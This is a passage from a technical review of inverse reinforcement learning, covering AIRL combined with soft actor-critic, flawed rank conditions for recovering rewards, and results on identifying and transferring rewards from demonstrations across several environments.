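Another problem with combining AIRL and soft actor-critic is that the policy receives an entropy bonus twice. AIRL's log-odds reward, f − log π, already includes one, and soft actor-critic adds its own. Suppose a demonstrator makes a single choice between two actions and picks the first 90% of the time. The learner settles at 86% with α = 0.2, and at 75% with α = 1. Giving soft actor-critic f alone, with α = 1, would avoid the double count. Zhan and colleagues' method also passes the log-odds to soft actor-critic, so it has the same problem.

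The paper's remedy is to learn the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that trains mainly on fresh data from the current policy, and to switch to soft actor-critic in the new environment. It tests this on five transfers:

- from a maze with its opening on the right to one with its opening on the left
- from the same starting maze to a more complicated one
- from a different, intermediate maze to that complicated one
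- from the healthy ant to the ant with disabled legs
- from the healthy ant to an ant with legs twice as long

Over five random seeds, the combination performed nearly as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly whichever algorithm optimised them afterwards. The good results also held for rewards saved at several points late in training, so they don't depend on stopping at one particular point.

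These experiments support the practical advice, but they don't show that entropy is the cause, because PPO and soft actor-critic also differ in how they reuse data and estimate values. A test of TD3, which reuses data but has no entropy bonus, could have separated these explanations, but TD3's results varied so much between seeds that it didn't imitate reliably. The ordinary maze and ant simulators have little or no randomness in their transitions, so success there is weak evidence about stochastic environments.

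It is also unclear which reward the method transfers. The algorithm as written reuses the discriminator's log-odds, f − log π, instead of g. The −log π term is just an entropy bonus if π is the policy now being trained, but it penalises the actions the demonstrator favoured if π is the old policy.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, drops the entropy argument and attributes the same experimental results to the variance of learning from old data. Its calculation weights each update by the ratio of the current policy's action probability to that of the policy that collected the data. Old data make this ratio vary, which makes the updates noisier. But the calculation doesn't explain why one algorithm produced better rewards than the other, because standard soft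 actor-critic doesn't use such ratios, while PPO does when it makes several updates from one batch.

### A rank condition on the wrong matrix

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also replaces the decomposability condition with a condition on the matrix

P(s'|s) = Σ π(a|s)T(s'|s,a), with the sum over actions a.

P gives the probability of each next state when the demonstrator chooses the action. The proposed condition is rank(P − I) = n − 1, where I is the identity matrix.

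The derivation starts correctly. Let b(s) be the error r'(s) − r(s). As in the proof of Theorem 5.1,

b(s) = γE[ψ(s') | s,a] − ψ(s), for every action a.

Averaging this over the demonstrator's actions gives (γP − I)ψ = b. The paper then solves the equation with zero in place of b. As γ approaches 1, the rank condition allows only constant solutions for ψ, and the paper concludes that b is constant too.

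But b is the unknown error in the reward, so setting it to zero assumes what the proof is meant to show. If b is kept, the averaged equation doesn't restrict ψ, since any ψ gives some b. The restriction came from requiring the same b for every action, and averaging over actions removes that requirement. The limit doesn't help either, because for any γ below 1, γP − I has full rank in every environment. The equation with zero on the right therefore has only the solution ψ = 0 and can't be used to distinguish good environments from bad ones.

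The example with L, M and R satisfies the proposed condition. The demonstrator picks action a with probability 0.611, so every row of P is approximately (0.305, 0.389, 0.305), and P − I has rank 2, as required for three states. Yet in this example, a reward for being in R and a reward for being in L lead to the same demonstrator policy.

The condition can also fail when the reward is recoverable. The paper gives this matrix as an environment from which AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward:

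| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From state 2 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| From state 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

P alone does not determine whether the reward is recoverable. In this example, P − I has rank 1. Suppose three deterministic actions lead from state 2 to the three states, and the demonstrator picks each a third of the time. These equal frequencies imply that all three states have equal value. If the same number of actions is available everywhere and γ is between 0 and 1, every state must then have the same reward, so the policy determines the reward up to a constant. If all three actions instead led to a uniformly random state, P would be the same, but the policy would provide no information about the reward.

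The rank of P − I depends on how many separate groups of states the demonstrator can settle in permanently. It is n − 1 exactly when there is one such group. The matrix above has two, state 1 and state 3. Whether the reward is recoverable depends instead on how the effects of different actions compare, which the action-difference matrix records.

### Random transition matrices

The follow-up keeps the same proof, including the step that replaces b with zero, and calls the condition "necessary and sufficient". The two examples above show that it is neither. Zhang and colleagues then ask how often the condition holds when the dynamics are unknown. They draw each row of P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely, and study P − I as n grows.

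One singular value of P − I is always zero, because each row of P sums to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the others differ from 1 by at most roughly n^(−1/4), where n is the number of states. This is because each entry of P is close to 1/n when n is large, so P is roughly the matrix for moving to a uniformly random state, plus a little noise. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this result. Zhang and colleagues also extend it to environments in which obstacles rule out some transitions, as long as the obstacles affect few rows of P.

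This doesn't repair the argument, although it makes the rank condition look easy to satisfy. The calculation samples P directly and doesn't include the separate actions, so it would give the same answer even if all actions had identical effects, in which case the policy would carry no information about the reward.

The same random model gives a less encouraging result when applied to the correct matrix, the action-difference matrix. With n = 900 states and two actions, each with its own transition matrix whose rows are drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, the action-difference matrix has rank n − 1 with probability 1. But its largest singular value is only about 0.09, and its smallest nonzero ones are far closer to zero. Either action can send the agent almost anywhere, so the demonstrator's choice hardly changes the average value of the next state. The reward can be recovered from the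 exact policy but possibly not from an estimated one, and this problem gets worse as n grows.

The transition matrices of real mazes and robots also differ from these random matrices, because an agent can usually reach only nearby states in one step. For a random walk on a ring of 900 cells, the smallest nonzero singular value of P − I is about 0.00002, far from 1. In Zhang and colleagues' own maze simulations, the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers widen.

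### Kang's requirements for AIRL

Kang's lecture note of June 2026 states the conditions under which AIRL does recover a reward. Its Proposition 3.8 requires that

- the true reward, g and h depend on the state alone
- transitions are deterministic
- every state can follow some state, and chains of shared predecessors link all states
- training reaches the exact optimum, with f equal to the demonstrator's advantage on every possible transition.

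The conclusion is the same as in Theorem C.1. Kang calls all four requirements "load-bearing" because dropping any one of them brings back the ambiguity from reward shaping. The guarantee does need all four, but AIRL can still succeed in a particular environment that violates one, as it did in Fu and colleagues' random decision processes.

The requirement of determinism can be relaxed slightly. Suppose transitions are stochastic, the action-difference matrix has rank n − 1, and AIRL still fits the advantage exactly. Averaging f over next states shows that g explains the demonstrator's policy with h as its value function, so g must be the true reward up to a constant. But an exact fit also requires h to be equal at all possible outcomes of an action, so this result covers only noise that moves the agent between states of equal value.

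Training reaches the exact optimum only if the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator is flexible enough to represent the best possible classifier. If either condition fails, Kang explains, f reflects the current state of the training game instead of the demonstrator's advantage.

Small errors can add up even under deterministic dynamics. Suppose an agent can step left, step right or stay in a corridor of 100 cells, numbered from 0 to 99, and γ is 0.9. If h is too high by 0.0111 times the cell's number, and g by a tenth of that, f is off by only 0.01 for a step in either direction and isn't off for staying. A discriminator that should output 0.5 would output at most 0.5025. But g is too high by 0.11 in the last cell, so staying there forever is worth 1.1 more than it should be, compared with staying in the first cell. An error too small to notice in any single transition can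 therefore mislead an agent in an environment where it can move quickly between the two ends.

Whether the first requirement is met depends on the task, and no change to the training method can ensure it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that economic applications rarely meet it, because what people gain from a decision usually depends on the decision itself. For the rest of the lecture note, Kang therefore returns to fixing the reward of a reference action. This approach doesn't require deterministic transitions or linked states, but the analyst has to know that action's reward.

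## 2021 to 2026: demonstrations from more than one environment

Restricting a reward to states rules out most shaping by assumption. An observer can instead watch the same demonstrator, with the same reward, under different dynamics. A reward that has absorbed shaping may explain the behaviour in one environment but usually predicts the wrong behaviour in another.

### Intersecting what each environment leaves open

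Under fixed dynamics, two state-action rewards have the same soft-optimal policy if they differ by v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a] for some function v. We therefore can't detect an error of this form in a learned reward by watching the demonstrator in one environment. With n states, these errors form an n-dimensional subspace. If we watch the demonstrator in two environments, an error goes undetected only if it belongs to both environments' subspaces, as constant errors always do.

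The state-only rewards also form a subspace, so an observer can combine the two approaches by intersecting that subspace with the sets of rewards that explain the demonstrator in each of two environments. In the example with states L, M and R, where a leads to L or R with equal probability and b leads to M, every state-only reward of the form (c, 0, 1 − c) explains the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator also picks b 71% of the time in a second environment, where a leads to L and b leads to R. This implies that R is worth 1 more than L, so c must be 0. The second environment adds the row (1, 0, −1) to the action-difference matrix, whose only distinct row was (½, −1, ½). This raises the rank from 1 to 2, as three states require. The second environment alone is not enough, because neither action leads to M there.

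Stacking rows like this is a valid test here because the next state doesn't depend on the current one. In general, the two environments may need different functions v to produce the same error, so the test has to allow a separate v for each.

Without the state-only restriction, these two environments leave an error undetected. Suppose the learned reward adds a bonus of 3 in M and 2 in R to the true reward, and a penalty of 1.8 for taking b. In the original environment, b leads to a bonus of 3 and a to an average bonus of 1. The difference of 2, discounted to 1.8, cancels the penalty. In the other environment, b leads to a bonus of 2 and a to none, so the penalty cancels again. But if a led to M and b to L, the learned reward would favour a by 4.5 more than it should. Watching the demonstrator in that third environment would reveal the error, as would knowing that the true reward is state-only,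 which rules out a penalty for b.

### Rank conditions for two environments

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine a state-action reward up to a constant if the equation

v(s) − γ₁E₁[ v(s') | s,a ] = w(s) − γ₂E₂[ w(s') | s,a ], for all s and a,

has only solutions in which v or w is constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation and proved that the condition is also necessary. Write T₁(a) and T₂(a) for the tables of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. Place the blocks

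[ I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

for all actions on top of one another. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. In the L, M, R example the rank is 4 instead of the required 5, because of the error with the charge for b.

Rolland and colleagues also cover rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. For a state-only reward, the features indicate which state the agent is in, so d = n and the enlarged matrix must have rank 3n − 1. In the example, its rank is 8, as required.

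Two demonstrators with different discount factors can replace two sets of dynamics. The action-difference matrix must then have rank n − 1, which is also the condition for recovering a state-only reward from one demonstrator. The reason is clearest when one demonstrator has a discount factor of 0. That demonstrator ignores the future, so its choices reveal exactly how much it prefers one action to another in each state. The remaining unknown is a function of the state, as it would be if the observer had assumed a state-only reward, but here the observer infers the reward differences between actions from the demonstrator's choices.

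Cao and colleagues tested this on their random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. With demonstrators at discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, the errors in the fitted reward were about a tenth as large as with one demonstrator. Rolland and colleagues ran tests with 18 states and 5 actions, in which two random environments met the rank condition for all 100 random seeds. So did two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often moves went astray.

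Errors in estimated transition probabilities can make the matrix's rank look sufficient when it isn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the estimation error for each action's transition table. With four actions, a larger discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

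These theorems assume that both environments share one reward r(s,a). If the demonstrator's reward also depends on the next state, the average reward for an action changes with the dynamics, and there may be no single table r(s,a) that fits both policies. Learning a full r(s,a,s') takes many more environments. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 1,008 numbers to learn, excluding harmless potential shaping. Each policy supplies 48, so learning them all takes at least 21 environments.

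### Errors that no environment reveals

Some errors, such as the one on the chessboard-coloured grid, belong to the subspace of every available environment. The observer cannot detect that error with any arrangement of the walls.

Rolland and colleagues prove a similar result for exogenous variables, which neither the agent nor the rest of the state influences. If the weather is part of the state, a bonus for sunny days never affects behaviour, so no number of demonstrators can reveal it. Restricting the reward to states doesn't help, because the bonus is state-only. The bonus is harmless unless new dynamics give the agent some control over the weather.

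Transfer to one particular environment requires less than full identification. Every reward that fits the first two environments is also correct in a third if and only if any error that leaves the optimal policy unchanged in both also leaves it unchanged in the third. Rolland and colleagues express this condition as an equality between two ranks, which extends the earlier test for one known change of dynamics.

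The experiment uses a windy grid with 400 states, where the state includes a randomly drawn wind direction. After four demonstrators with different wind distributions, further ones added no information, so even many demonstrators did not determine the reward. The learned reward still produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

Another test uses a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its choices. Two environments gave a rank of 552, below the required 799, but any reward that fitted both was also correct in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two environments determined all three weights exactly. Investment is the firm's action, so this example shows that a restriction can remove the ambiguity without making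 the reward state-only.

### When demonstrations are finite

The rank conditions assume that the policies are known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that meeting such a condition can help very little when the number of demonstrations is finite. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward r is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small.

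The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is small, the reversed reward −r fits both demonstrators' behavior almost as well as the true reward r. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, a demonstrator in state 0 takes the special action with probability 0.488 under r and 0.512 under −r, and all other choices are even under both. An observer would need about 7,500 recorded choices in state 0 to tell the two rewards apart with 98% reliability. If new dynamics let the agent choose its next state freely, it chooses state 1 with probability 0.71 under r and 0.29 under −r.

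The problem is that the two subspaces of undetectable errors almost coincide. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how close they are with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

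The angle affects how far the learned reward can be from the true one. If the two sets of fitting rewards are drawn as lines, they cross at the true reward. The learned reward has to lie at that crossing when the policies are exact, but when they are imperfect it only has to lie within some distance d of each line, so it can be anywhere in the overlap of two strips. If the lines cross at a small angle θ, the overlap is long and thin, and its far corners are d/sin(θ/2) from the true reward.

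The resulting guarantee covers all new dynamics. If neither demonstrator falls short of the optimum under the learned reward by more than ε̂, an agent that optimises the learned reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [ ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ]

under the true one, where η and σ depend on the entropy term, the environments and the allowed rewards. In the example with β = 0.05, θ₂ is about 1.9 degrees and 1/sin²(θ₂/2) about 3,800, compared with 2 for perpendicular subspaces.

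The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting losses. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, an entropy weight of 1 and rewards of magnitude at most 1, its constants multiply ε̂ by more than 10¹⁴ even at the best angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their constants are worst-case figures, and that a different kind of entropy keeps the constants from growing exponentially with the planning horizon.

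They also bound the loss when there is only one demonstrator and the dynamics change slightly. Here the largest principal angle between the old and new environments should be small. It therefore helps if the training environments differ from each other and the new environment resembles one of them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran experiments in a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra cell with probability β. They gave one demonstrator a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 1,000,000, then tested the learned rewards in a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions' effects swapped. Stronger wind increased θ₂ and brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and policies trained on that reward did better in both tests.

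### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

A lab can often change an object's weight or friction cheaply but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which environments to collect demonstrations in. They assume a finite list of known environments, a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known entropy weight, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action.

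Their method first uses the environments in turn. It then calculates how strongly the demonstrator's policy in each environment would respond to every possible change in the reward weights. It picks the environment where the policy responds most to changes that the earlier demonstrations provide little information about, collects a demonstration there, refits the reward and repeats.

Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the worst loss over the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Apart from the warm-up, this rate doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. Their guarantee for continuing to use the environments in turn, however, gets worse as the list grows. An environment outside the list adds a loss from errors that can't show up in any listed environment, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

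They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each run used 10 training environments and 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of training environments differ by about the same amount, while the "mixed" sets contain both similar and very different pairs.

| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
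|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When all the environments are informative, using several matters far more than choosing them carefully. The choice matters in the mixed sets, where cycling through the environments wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The last two rows repeat a result from Fu and colleagues' maze, where a state-action reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a copied policy.

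The version without a warm-up did best, although the theorem doesn't cover it. On a set of 100 small mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same loss that taking turns reached with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. The demonstrator moves at random in those mazes, which shows that it values all the reachable cells equally.

Choosing environments can also help when demonstrators are strictly optimal and their behaviour shows only the best action. Cao and colleagues cite a proof by Amin and colleagues that suitably chosen environments determine a state-only reward up to scale and a constant for such demonstrators. If the observer cut the link between P and the goal on the earlier ring of eight cells, a single demonstration from P would separate the two rewards that had looked identical. A demonstrator that wants to be at the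 goal would take the long way round, while one that dislikes distance would stay at P.

### Using data from the target environment

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which demonstrations come only from the source environment. The data from the target environment are recorded transitions, which show what actions do there, but whoever took those actions need not share the demonstrator's reward.

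Data from one environment can't determine a state-action reward, so Hao and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the average reward of some fixed way of acting in each state, such as always giving a patient no treatment. The obvious method then estimates the reward from the source and plans with it in the target, so any remaining error in the source estimate carries over to the target reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the Bellman equations of both environments together. In effect, this measures how far the source estimate is from satisfying its own Bellman equation and corrects the target equation for the resulting error in the reward. The correction removes the effect of that shortfall to first order, but errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain.

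The comparison used a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatments, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest entropy weight, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the resulting policies hardly improved, with the loss of reward falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

With unlimited data, both methods converge to the same reward. If the assumed reward for no treatment is wrong, that reward is also wrong and includes shaping absorbed from the source environment. Solving the equations jointly reduces estimation error but doesn't replace demonstrations from another environment.

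### Extra demonstrations or a state-only assumption

With 16 states and 4 actions, a state-only reward has 15 unknowns, not counting the constant, compared with 63 for a state-action reward. If the state-only assumption is correct and the action-difference matrix has full rank, a second environment isn't necessary. If the assumption is wrong, more data from the same environment may never reveal the error.

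In the earlier example with a penalized action, x carries the penalty and leads to state X, while y carries none and leads to state Y. Once the destinations are swapped, the state-only reward that fitted the training data predicts that the demonstrator will pick y 27% of the time, but the true figure is 95%. Observing five choices after the swap would probably be enough to show that this reward is wrong. The demonstrator picks y all five times with probability 0.78, and under the state-only reward this would happen about once in 700 attempts.

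The same observations can replace the assumption. In training, the log-odds of y over x are 1, which equals the penalty for x minus the advantage of X over Y. After the exchange they are 3, which equals the penalty plus the advantage. The penalty is therefore 2 and the advantage 1. Estimating both numbers accurately takes more than five choices, but a few choices can refute a bad state-only reward if the second environment differs enough. In a nearly identical environment, refuting it could take thousands, as with the reversed reward.

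Using a second environment assumes that the demonstrator has adapted to it. A demonstrator that keeps acting out of habit after its actions start leading to different states would show the same policy in both environments. The reward log π(a|s) fits that behaviour exactly, and if the rank condition holds, it is the only reward that does, up to a constant. The observer would then conclude that the demonstrator cares only about which actions it takes. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one demonstrator while its environment changes, as happens constantly in finance, but this too requires recordings made after the demonstrator has adapted.
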